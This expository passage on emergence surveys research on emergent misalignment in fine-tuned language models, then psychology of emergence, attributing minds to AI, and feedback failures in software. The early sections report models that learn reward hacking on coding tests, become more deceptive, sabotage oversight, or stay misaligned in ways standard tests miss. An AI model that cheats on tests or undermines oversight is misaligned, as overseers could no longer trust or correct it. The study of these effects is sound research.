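Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Steering with the most effective single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The researchers had chosen candidate features partly by their descriptions, so they also steered with 50 features per model picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. These almost never produced coherent misaligned answers.

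They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the features come from pre-training, although the developers haven't published the models' training text. Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Villainous subject matter is therefore not enough, and either the question-and-answer form or the phrasing of machine-written text must matter too.

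### Do all misaligned models share one direction?

Turner, Soligo and other researchers reproduced the effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues report that the smallest had 0.5 billion parameters, and that at 14 billion parameters the rate of misaligned answers reached 40% while 99% of answers remained coherent.

The same researchers extracted a direction from each misaligned model by comparing its average activity during misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarity between directions from models trained on different datasets was mostly above 0.8. Removing such a direction from a model's activity reduced the model's misalignment. The high similarity seemed to show that different kinds of bad data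 lead to the same internal change.

But the datasets all gave bad advice, about medicine, finance or extreme sports, so they differed in subject but not in form. Li and colleagues confirmed that the directions for medical and financial advice were highly similar (0.77) in an open model called Olmo. The average similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical-advice direction instead reduced the rate to 1.3%.

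They also rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Both kinds of rewriting reduced misalignment by about half on average. A single direction for misalignment in general can't account for these results, even if one direction works well for a family of similar datasets.

### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking can also spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. In a November 2025 Anthropic study, models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in other ways. The misbehaviour spread less when the training instructions described the cheating as permitted.

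This technique is called inoculation prompting. It follows the same logic as the teaching examples in the original experiment. If the instructions allow a shortcut, taking it reveals little about the model's character, so training is less likely to strengthen a malicious persona. The model can still learn to take the shortcut.

Nadaf tested part of this explanation on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. A suitable instruction reduced how strongly the first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers. A scrambled version of the same length had about a tenth of the effect, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. But Nadaf did not continue training to see whether the final model behaved better.

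How far cheating spreads also depends on how much the training context differs from the model's usual one. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models under prompts that assigned a persona, such as "Competitor" or "Playful Mentor". For some models, they first trained the persona to respond to 8,000 web texts as the model does by default. Reward hacking learned under such a persona then spread much more widely. For Competitor, a measure of how far the cheating stayed confined to its training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. This suggests that an instruction can contain a behaviour only while the model treats the situation it describes as different from ordinary use.

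Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to the full range of harmful answers. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active. A developer who ran only the main test would have missed these changes.

### How little retraining it takes

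A small amount of further fine-tuning can undo much of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the misalignment came from training on code.

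The fast recovery fits the leading explanation. If bad data mainly strengthens an existing persona, a little good data could weaken it again without teaching the model hundreds of separate answers. But the narrow habit partly survived. After retraining on health advice, the model still wrote insecure code more often than after retraining on secure code. Some other misbehaviour also stayed above its original level on a broader set of tests.

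A low score after retraining may also be misleading. Dubiński, Betley and other researchers argue in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common interventions can leave a model that behaves well on standard questions but badly when something in the prompt resembles its earlier training. The 2025 retraining results don't rule this out, so a developer would need to test the retrained model on prompts that resemble the original bad data as well as on ordinary questions.

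### Rival explanations

Results from comparison models suggest that fine-tuning does more than wear away earlier safety training, the rival explanation implied by the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training a model to comply with harmful requests weakens its safety training without making it volunteer harmful advice. Base models, which have had no safety training, also become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Betley and colleagues had to put their questions to these models inside a programming task, because the models answered everything with code. That makes the exact rates unreliable, but many of the harmful answers had nothing to do with security flaws.

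Another possible explanation is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. A rule such as "give harmful advice" has no conditions, while "give harmful advice only about medicine" also requires the model to check the subject. If the broad rule fits the training data equally well, training does not push the model to learn the restriction. Soligo and other researchers argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the persona account, because an existing representation of a harmful speaker could make the broad rule easier to learn.

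Nadaf tried to determine whether the broad change in behaviour comes from an inference about the speaker or is an accidental by-product of optimisation. If the inference account is right, the link between different subjects should exist before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the original Qwen model process the same response twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after that of a careful one. Because the response was identical, differences in the model's activity came from the description.

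For each of four subjects, these differences gave a subspace, a set of directions, with four dimensions out of a possible 5,120. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where random ones would overlap by about 0.0008. Nadaf then intervened on the shared directions:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona directions removed from the activity | 0.0% |
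| Fine-tuning with random directions removed instead | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona directions added | Up to 45.4%, rising with the amount added |

This is good evidence that the directions existed before the harmful training and that such training relies on them. It is weaker evidence that they represent malice in particular, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Its score on that behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing any bad speaker at all.

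Another result is hard to reconcile with the inference account. The first training step on insecure code moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than a first step on the same code with a teaching request, as the account predicts, but a first step on harmless chat moved it further than either. After 375 steps, models trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on ordinary insecure code, so the study did not reproduce the original difference at this scale. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only one model.

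### Predicting the spread before training

Li and colleagues propose instead that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They took 822 prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts that were further away tended to receive less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that had not been fine-tuned showed almost no such pattern.

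The correlation looks stronger than it would for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts at a time and reported the best layer of each model. In three of their four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Distance also did not predict the effect of adding random tokens to a question. To predict that, the researchers had to fit a new direction to the harmfulness scores of the fine-tuned models.

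Li and colleagues argue that their results rule out a general evil persona. When they simply instructed models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was close to zero. But individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and Olmo's correlation was about the same under the evil instruction as after fine-tuning. The results count against a complete switch to a single evil persona that behaves the same everywhere, but they are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens several persona features by amounts that depend on the prompt. The word "persona" can make these features sound more unified than they are.

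*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a more precise regularity. If p is how often a model shows the trained behaviour in its training domain, and q is how often it does so in another domain, the two approximately follow

Φ⁻¹(q) = a + bΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and a and b are the intercept and slope of the line. For each pair of domains, the slope was about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings. Suppose, for illustration, that a is −1 and b is 1. A model that gives unsafe advice 50% of the time in the first domain would then do so 16% of the time in the second. If the first rate rose to 84%, the second would rise to 50%.

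A developer who uses ordinary fine-tuning can't expect to limit the spread of unsafe behaviour just by adjusting the settings, because this also limits how well the model learns the intended behaviour. But updating only the last three layers could preserve that learning without the unsafe spread. So a narrow solution exists in at least some cases, and ordinary training tends not to produce it.

### More than unexpected?

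In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues defend their use of "emergent". They rely on the 2022 definition, which is based on model size, and add that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted the behaviour. The referee called the term a misuse of language from complex-systems research and asked them to change it. They kept it, partly because later papers had already adopted it.

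The 2022 definition fits this effect poorly. Larger models usually show more misalignment, but training on bad advice produced it even in models with 0.5 billion parameters, so whether a small model seems to lack the effect depends on the training data. The effect is also less surprising now that researchers can partly predict how far the behaviour will spread.

The evidence from inside the models makes a better case for emergence. Unlike the GPS fault in the Nashville test, this effect is hard to explain in terms of the design, because nothing in the code, weights and loss links a file permission to advice about a husband. A persona feature provides that link. It predicts changes on many subjects, and researchers can change a model's answers by adding or removing it. This is the kind of summary variable that Krakauer and colleagues require.

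One variable isn't enough to describe the change, however. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature. An adequate description would need several features and some information about the form of the training data. It would also need to explain how the features interact with each other and with a prompt to produce a particular answer, which Wang and colleagues don't know. "Emergent" is therefore justified here as a claim about the level of description, though the description is incomplete. Bedau's definition gives the term less support, because any reliable forecast made before training would be a way to derive the spread of misbehaviour without running the training.

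## Psychological accounts of emergence

Psychology offers two explanations of emergent behaviour. The first concerns the system, in which many simple units that learn gradually can together behave as if they followed rules or passed through stages. The second concerns the observer, who may see purposes and plans in behaviour that has a much simpler cause. McKenzie similarly distinguishes what happens in the system under study from what happens in the brains of its investigators.

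### Rule-like behaviour from simple units

Connectionism is an approach to psychology that models the mind as a network of neuron-like units, with knowledge stored in the strengths of the connections between them. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010) argue that human thought and language emerge from many simple processes, none of which is a thought. They compare this to an anthill. Ants carry grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, which produces an elaborate network of passages that no ant planned.

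One example is the English past tense, in which "bake" becomes "baked" but "take" becomes "took". In a traditional account, speakers apply a rule to regular verbs and keep a separate list of exceptions. A connectionist model uses one network for both. Training on each verb adjusts the same weights, so the many verbs that end in "-ed" make that ending likely for a new verb, while enough training on "take" preserves "took". A linguist can describe most of the network's output with a rule, although nobody programmed a rule into it.

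McClelland and colleagues think such descriptions are sometimes useful but often misleading. In speech, for example, "memory" has more than two syllables but fewer than three. Similarly, a strict family tree of animals doesn't represent what predatory birds, fish and mammals have in common. A network adjusts its weights to improve its predictions, and can end up with a blend of several structures instead of a single one such as a tree.

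Another of their examples is a network that learns facts about living things. Given "canary" and "can", it should respond with "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing". It first learns to separate plants from animals and later separates different kinds of animal, although nobody gave it a list of categories or a timetable for learning them. In one version, dogs were more common than other animals in the training data, and the network for a time called a goat a dog.

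### Does structure have to come first?

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, defended the opposite strategy in the same journal issue. They start from the problem that a mind has to solve, which is usually to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and work down towards the brain. In their models, a learner weighs up hypotheses using Bayes' rule,

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′).

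Here p(h) is how probable the learner considered hypothesis h before seeing the data d, p(d | h) is how probable h makes the data, and the sum covers every hypothesis h′ under consideration. If two hypotheses each start at 50% and one makes the data three times as likely as the other does, its probability rises to 75%.

The hypotheses can include whole structures. In one experiment, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins shared some property, and then judged whether all mammals were likely to have it. A model that arranged the animals in a tree predicted these judgements better than one that placed them on a two-dimensional map. For questions about artefacts found near American cities, the map model predicted better. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that people use different kinds of representation for different subjects, whereas connectionist models typically use one kind for everything.

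They call highly structured representations "arguably necessary" for explaining many functions of cognition, which is weaker than saying that every model must assume them. They deny any prior commitment to one type of representation, and even allow a neural network's weights to serve as hypotheses. They also point out that every model, including a connectionist one, restricts what it can learn. McClelland and colleagues accept this, but prefer general restrictions, such as the network's layout and learning procedure, to ready-made trees or grammars. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much structure researchers should specify rather than leave to learning.

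Griffiths and colleagues organise their approach around neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem, the procedure that solves it and the hardware that runs the procedure. *Interactive effects of explicit emergent structure* (2023) objects that Marr's scheme largely leaves out how one level emerges from another, which is what connectionists most want to explain.

Language models have weakened part of the case against connectionism. Griffiths and colleagues imagined a child who believes that dolphins are fish until an adult tells her they are mammals. They argued that a learner with an explicit system of categories could rearrange it after hearing one sentence, but a connectionist model could not easily do so. McClelland and colleagues replied that deep changes in people's concepts take years. Modern neural networks can use in-context learning to apply a new fact from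 the prompt immediately, without any change to their weights.

Griffiths and colleagues wrote in 2010 that, of the approaches psychologists had considered, structured statistical models came closest to human performance in areas such as language and vision. Neural networks have since outperformed those models in these areas. But a language model learns from far more language than any child hears, so its success shows that gradual weight adjustment can produce these abilities, not whether children acquire them in the same way.

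Another of their objections still applies. Researchers might simulate a complex network and find that it solves a problem, but not know how or why.

### Stages without a stage mechanism

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, answered this objection for one simple type of network, the deep linear network, by deriving a formula for its whole course of learning. A deep linear network has at least two layers of weights, and its units only add up their weighted inputs. It can't calculate anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently because how fast one layer changes depends on the weights in the others, as in the earlier example of two weights that affect the output only through their product.

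The network learns which properties go with which items, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Singular value decomposition breaks the correlations between items and properties into separate regularities, each with a strength s. The regularity that distinguishes animals from plants is stronger than the narrower one that distinguishes birds from fish, because it accounts for more of the data.

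If the network starts with a very small amount a₀ of a regularity, the amount it has learned by time t is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve that rises from a₀ to s. The time it takes is about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), which is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the regularity.

Suppose one regularity has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, with τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001. The formula gives these shares learned:

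| Time | Strong regularity, two layers | Weak regularity, two layers | Either regularity, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 96% | 99% |

A psychologist who tested the two-layer network at time 2 would find that it could tell animals from plants but could barely tell birds from fish. At time 5 it could do both. She might conclude that it had moved from one developmental stage to the next, although the learning rule never changed and nothing in the network marked the transition. The network has half learned the strong regularity (animals versus plants) at time 1.33 and the weak one (birds versus fish) at time 3.45. The ratio of these times is 2.6 instead of 3 because of the logarithm in the formula. A single-layer network has no such stages because it learns both regularities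 at the same rate.

Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. When the network has learned about animals in general but not yet how birds differ from fish, it predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, until it learns that distinction and the prediction weakens. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children saying that worms have bones, which they can't have learned from experience. They prove that a single-layer network never makes this kind of temporary mistake.

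The theory also predicts a threshold that depends on the data. Suppose that, among N items and M features, a category consists of K items that tend to share L features. The network learns the category only if

C = SNR × KL / √(NM)

is greater than 1, where SNR measures how much more common those features are inside the category than outside it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 features has a C of about 1.26, so the network learns it. With 30 items and 30 features, C is about 0.71, and the network doesn't learn the category at all.

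These results assume linear units, small starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs. In simulations of a nonlinear network, categories also separate from broad to fine. The match with children is only qualitative, so it doesn't establish that children's stages have this cause. But the results do mean that stages alone are not evidence of a mechanism specifically for producing them.

The formula also counts against calling the stages weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because it gives the network's state at any time without simulating the steps in between. The stages better fit the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, since a few strengths predict what the network will learn next.

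### Reading minds into simple behaviour

Researchers can mistake the result of many simple processes for a belief. In a test devised by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A while a baby watches, and the baby retrieves it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B. Babies of 8 to 10 months still reach towards A. The traditional explanation is that they don't yet believe that objects exist independently of their own actions.

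McClelland and colleagues prefer a model of how a baby plans a reach. Seeing the toy hidden at B increases activity for a reach towards B, but this activity fades during the delay, and the memory of earlier reaches to A biases the baby towards A. The model correctly predicted that babies would sometimes make the error when no toy was hidden, and that the error would disappear if the experimenter changed the baby's posture before the last reach. A false belief about objects does not easily explain either result.

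People also attribute minds to things that have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a section that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in terms of geometry. The others described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and escaped. The film shows that a few cues are enough for people to see minds in moving shapes, but Heider and Simmel had designed the movements, so it doesn't show that any motion would have this effect.

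Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, described in 1966, provided such cues in conversation. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by searching the user's sentence for keywords and rearranging the words around them. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA matched the pattern "you … me", kept the word in between and asked what made the user think it hated them. If it found no keyword, it could reply with a remark such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

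ELIZA's replies each follow from its rules in a few steps, so they are not emergent by any of the stricter definitions, and any appearance of understanding came from the user.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing beliefs and goals to something, including a machine, can be a good way to predict its behaviour. He distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the physical stance calculates what will happen in its circuits, which is too slow to be practical. Someone who takes the design stance relies on knowing what the program is built to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and works out which move would be rational. If its opponent leaves a queen undefended, anyone who knows chess can predict that the computer will probably take it.

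Attributing beliefs and desires to a system is worthwhile only if it predicts something that simpler descriptions don't, or predicts it with much less effort. Dennett considered a lectern that "believes" it is at the centre of the civilised world and "wants" to stay there. The description fits, but anyone who knows that the lectern is a heavy piece of furniture can already predict that it won't move.

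By this standard, the stance works poorly for ELIZA. Someone who thinks that ELIZA understands hatred will expect sensible answers to further questions about it, and will soon be disappointed. The stance works better for the coding models that METR tested. Someone who assumes that a model is trying to score well would expect it to look for bugs in the test, and researchers can check whether it does.

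In a 1991 essay, *Real Patterns*, Dennett used gliders in the Game of Life to argue that a pattern is real if describing it allows efficient prediction, even when the prediction sometimes fails. This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues require of a coarse-graining. Dennett went further and held that a system has beliefs in the full sense if treating it as having beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance, reliably predicts its behaviour. Critics reply that a huge table of stored responses might be just as predictable without believing anything. Researchers can use the stance as a method without settling that dispute. But a successful prediction doesn't reveal what happens inside the system, so it can't replace the interventions that researchers used on Othello-GPT.

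### What people attribute to language models

Survey results depend heavily on the question asked. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one sees or hears things and feels pleasure or pain. The median estimate of the probability that some AI system already had it was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. For 2100, the medians were 60% and 70%.

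A study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) seems to conflict with this. According to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), most of their American participants attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to language models. The trend-research firm TrendWatching puts the figure at 67% of 300 people, and adds that those more familiar with ChatGPT were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot is conscious could belong to the 67%, so the study doesn't show that most people believe chatbots are conscious. *AI and Consciousness* also notes that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things.

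*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that surveys treat answers as beliefs, although people can say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it. People can also imply that a chatbot is conscious, for example by saying that it "cares".

A person could think that a chatbot has feelings and still oppose legal rights or personhood for AI. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), conducted in June among 2,585 respondents, 77% of registered voters said that people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for such rights or personhood.

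Dreksler and colleagues also found a possible reason why better performance leads people to see minds in AI. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. Among AI researchers, this was not the majority view for any ability on the list. Someone who thinks that only a feeling being can do a therapist's job may treat a helpful conversation as evidence of feelings, while someone who disagrees may see only skill.

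Experiments can test the observer's contribution more directly by changing what people expect while keeping the system the same. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people in public places to talk for 15 minutes to the same companion chatbot, Jackie. Half had read that Jackie's warmth was based on "deep mind and emotion", and half that it had no mind or emotion behind it. Afterwards, 12 of the 23 people in the first group chose a description of Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity as all or part of their answer, compared with 6 of the 23 in the second group.

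That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On a seven-point scale, ratings of the capacity to feel rose by 0.11 among people who had read about a mind and fell by 0.22 among the others. Ratings of the capacity to think and act rose by 0.52 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. The description did significantly affect how much people thought they could feel in sync with Jackie as a companion, but not how much they thought it could inspire or improve them. Banks and Li urge caution because the sample was small. Their results are consistent with expectations having either a modest effect or no effect on the perception of minds.

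### Separating the observer from the system

Attribution can make ordinary behaviour look emergent by changing how people describe it. "The model began to use the word 'wait' more often" describes a change in frequency, while "the model had an insight" suggests that a new ability appeared suddenly. DeepSeek's phrase "aha moment" also suggests a sudden new ability, even though DeepSeek's base model already wrote "Aha" before reinforcement learning.

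Selective sharing can also make a chatbot's rare outputs look like a consistent personality. Suppose a chatbot produces a remark that sounds self-aware once in 100,000 replies, simply because its training text contains such remarks. Ten million replies would then include about 100 of them. If users share only those, readers will not see how rare they are.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how an event turned out rate that outcome as more probable than people who don't know it do. A real surprise can therefore seem obvious afterwards. Knowing the outcome can also make unrelated earlier events look like steps towards it. After a chatbot gives a harmful answer, someone who rereads the conversation may see a plan in remarks that would otherwise have seemed merely odd. Tests that use surprise as a formal criterion are vulnerable to both errors.

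Several controls reduce these risks. Researchers can record their forecasts and define what will count as the behaviour before they look at any outputs. They can score every output, or a random sample, instead of selecting striking ones. Raters should not know which model or training method produced the outputs. A simple program such as ELIZA can serve as a baseline. If raters see as much understanding in its replies as in the model's, their ratings are not evidence that the model is doing anything more complex. Researchers can also test whether describing a system in terms of goals predicts its new behaviour better than the frequencies of its past behaviour do.

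Automated tests provide a stronger check. A program that counts Othello-GPT's legal moves gets the same total whether or not the researcher thinks the network understands the game. Similarly, the loss of the network that adds modulo 113 fell on sums that weren't in its training data, and calculating that loss didn't involve anyone's beliefs about the network. An observer effect changes what people perceive or report, so it can't explain a result that doesn't depend on anyone's perception.

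This argument is weaker when the automated judge is a language model. The misalignment scores that Betley and colleagues reported came from a model trained on human writing, which might share the human tendency to read malice into ambiguous answers. Researchers can compare its scores with scores given by people who don't know where the answers came from. People still choose what the test counts and what to call the result. For example, a test can establish that a model exploits bugs without showing that "scheming" is the right word for it.

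When an observer is part of the system, their mistakes can also help cause its behaviour. For example, an operator may misunderstand what an automated machine is doing and give it the wrong command.

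## Feedback between learned components, other software and people

Rushby studied the problem of systems that fail even though every component works as intended, which engineers faced long before they added components that learn.

### Failures that need no learning

Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, argued that engineers should catalogue the kinds of "emergent misbehavior" and their typical causes so that they can recognise new cases. The kinds he lists include thrashing, unwanted oscillation and unwanted synchronisation.

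A computer thrashes when its programs need more memory than it has. It moves one program's data to disk to make room for another, but the first program needs that data again a moment later. The computer soon spends most of its time moving data and does little useful work.

Oscillation often comes from old information. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, studied systems in which many independent users share resources and learn the status of those resources after a delay. Suppose 100 users choose between two servers using a minute-old report. It shows 60 users on server A and 40 on server B, so everyone chooses B. The next report shows all 100 on B, so everyone moves to A. Each choice is sensible given the report. The paper's remedies involve selectively misinforming users, which can stop them from all moving at once.

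Retries can cause another kind of collapse. LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes Netgear home routers that requested the time from a server at the University of Wisconsin. A router that received no reply within a second repeated the request every second until it got one. More than 700,000 of these routers were eventually sold. One morning in May 2003, the server's response time apparently passed one second. Routers that normally sent a request at most once a minute then began sending them at least 60 times as often, which kept the server too busy to reply in time. Traffic at the university's internet connection jumped from 20,000 to 60,000 packets (small units of data) per second, and the requests later reached about 270,000 per second.

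The retry rule was an overlooked interaction, and the usual remedy is simple: a device doubles its waiting time after each failed attempt.

### How routers fall into step

Synchronisation is harder to explain from the design alone. Routers forward data between networks, and many also send each other regular messages about the available routes. At Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988, each router of one type sent a message every 120 seconds. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) reports that within hours of a restart, all of them were sending their messages together. Engineers would instead expect routers that started at different moments to stay out of step.

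The cause lies in when a router resets its timer:

1. When router A's timer runs out, A takes c seconds to prepare and send its message. Only then does it reset the timer.
2. If router B's timer runs out during those c seconds, each router has to process the other's message as well as send its own. Both finish after 2c seconds and reset their timers at the same moment.
3. Their timers run out at almost the same moment in the next round, so the routers delay each other again. They stay together until random variation in their timers separates them by more than c seconds.
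4. The pair now takes slightly longer over each round than a lone router does. Its messages therefore come later and later relative to the others until it meets a third router, which joins the group.

Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers with an average timer setting of 121 seconds, a c of 0.11 seconds and random variation of up to r = 0.1 seconds either way. In one run, all 20 were in step after about a day. In another, which differed only in its random numbers, groups of up to five formed and broke up, and the routers were still out of step at the end.

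Whether a group takes over depends on whether it meets another router before it loses a member. On average, a group of i routers falls behind a lone router by (i − 1)(c − r/(i + 1)) seconds per round. The group loses its earliest member if that router's timer runs out more than c seconds before the next one, which has a probability of about (1 − c/2r)^i. With the simulation's values, the formulas give:

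| Routers in the group | Delay gained per round | Average rounds until it meets another router | Chance of losing a member per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 seconds | 83 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.37 seconds | 20 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.91 seconds | 12 | 0.03% |

A pair of synchronised routers almost always breaks up before a third joins, while a group of ten almost always keeps growing, so the change from disorder to order is abrupt. Adding routers also shortens the gaps between them, so small groups grow sooner. Floyd and Jacobson found that adding one router can turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic.

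Adding randomness to the timers helps groups break up, but it takes more than an engineer might guess. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where routers needed about 0.3 seconds to process a message, the random variation would have had to be at least a second.

There is less evidence that synchronisation harmed users. In 1992, Floyd and Jacobson sent test packets from Berkeley to MIT and found that some disappeared every 90 seconds. Routers along the way could not forward packets while they processed large routing updates. But nobody had direct evidence that those updates were synchronised, and a single busy router could have caused the same losses.

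In *11/3 Reviews* (2009), a discussion of Mogul's paper for a course at Brown University, Steve Gomez objected to the whole category of emergent behaviour. He argued that someone who writes software generally has a view of the whole system, so failing to predict its behaviour is no different from writing a bug. This is a fair description of Netgear's retry rule. It is less convincing for the routers, because Floyd and Jacobson warn that systems with weak links between their parts tend to synchronise, so fixing one instance of synchronisation is likely to make another appear.

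Floyd and Jacobson also describe the routers at the system level, using a simplified model that tracks only the size of the largest group. The model reproduces the abrupt change, but it predicts that synchronisation takes two or three times as long as in the simulations, so they call it explanatory rather than predictive. By the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, the model is a promising coarse-graining that needs more detail to make accurate forecasts.

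### What a learned component adds

An engineer can find the router problem by reading the rule for resetting the timer, but a learned component has no such rule to read, and its behaviour may also depend on faults elsewhere in the system.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) draw on their work at Google to describe the difficulties of maintaining learned components. One problem is entanglement, which they summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how to combine all its inputs, so a change to one input can make what it learned about the others wrong.

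Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a room from two thermometers, one that reads 3 degrees too high and another that reads 3 degrees too low. It learns in training to average them, so the errors cancel. An engineer then repairs the second thermometer. Every part of the system is now at least as good as before, but the model's estimate is 1.5 degrees too high until somebody retrains it. Tests of the repaired thermometer would not reveal the problem.

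Sculley and colleagues also warn about undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. If the building's heating software used the estimate, the repair would change the heating too.

Both effects are overlooked interactions, and they are hard to foresee because nobody has written these dependencies down.

A third problem, hidden feedback loops, takes longer to appear. A model's output can change the world in ways that affect the data it is next trained on. Two models can also affect each other's data this way without being directly connected.

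### Retraining on data the model has changed

Suppose a website predicts how many daily views a video will get, and recommends it more widely if the prediction is high. Ten people a day find the video for themselves, and each predicted view brings in b more through recommendations. Each day, the website retrains the model on the latest number of views, so

next estimate = 10 + b × last estimate.

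The table shows what happens if the first estimate is zero. A negative b describes self-defeating predictions, such as a forecast of heavy traffic that sends drivers to other roads. In the traffic example, the numbers are changes from a normal day, so they can be negative.

| b | Successive estimates | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | Grows without limit |
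| −1.2 | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | Swings more and more widely |

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the settled value, 10/(1 − b), by b. The distance shrinks if b is between −1 and 1 and grows outside that range. In practice, a limit such as the number of people who use the website eventually stops the growth.

A stable estimate can still mislead. When b is 0.5, the model eventually predicts 20 views and the video gets 20, so the prediction would pass a test of accuracy. But the model caused half of those views, so someone who used the prediction to measure interest in the video would overestimate that interest by a factor of two.

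*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalised this kind of example. Let θ be a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using that model. Retraining sets θₜ₊₁ to the parameters that give the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ). A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data from D(θ) gives the same θ.

Their condition for reaching such a point uses three numbers. Sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The second number, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

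εβ/γ < 1.

If the video model minimises squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition is again that b lies between −1 and 1. The theorem requires a loss with a single lowest point, which large neural networks generally don't have. For such networks, the theorem identifies what drives the loop but doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle.

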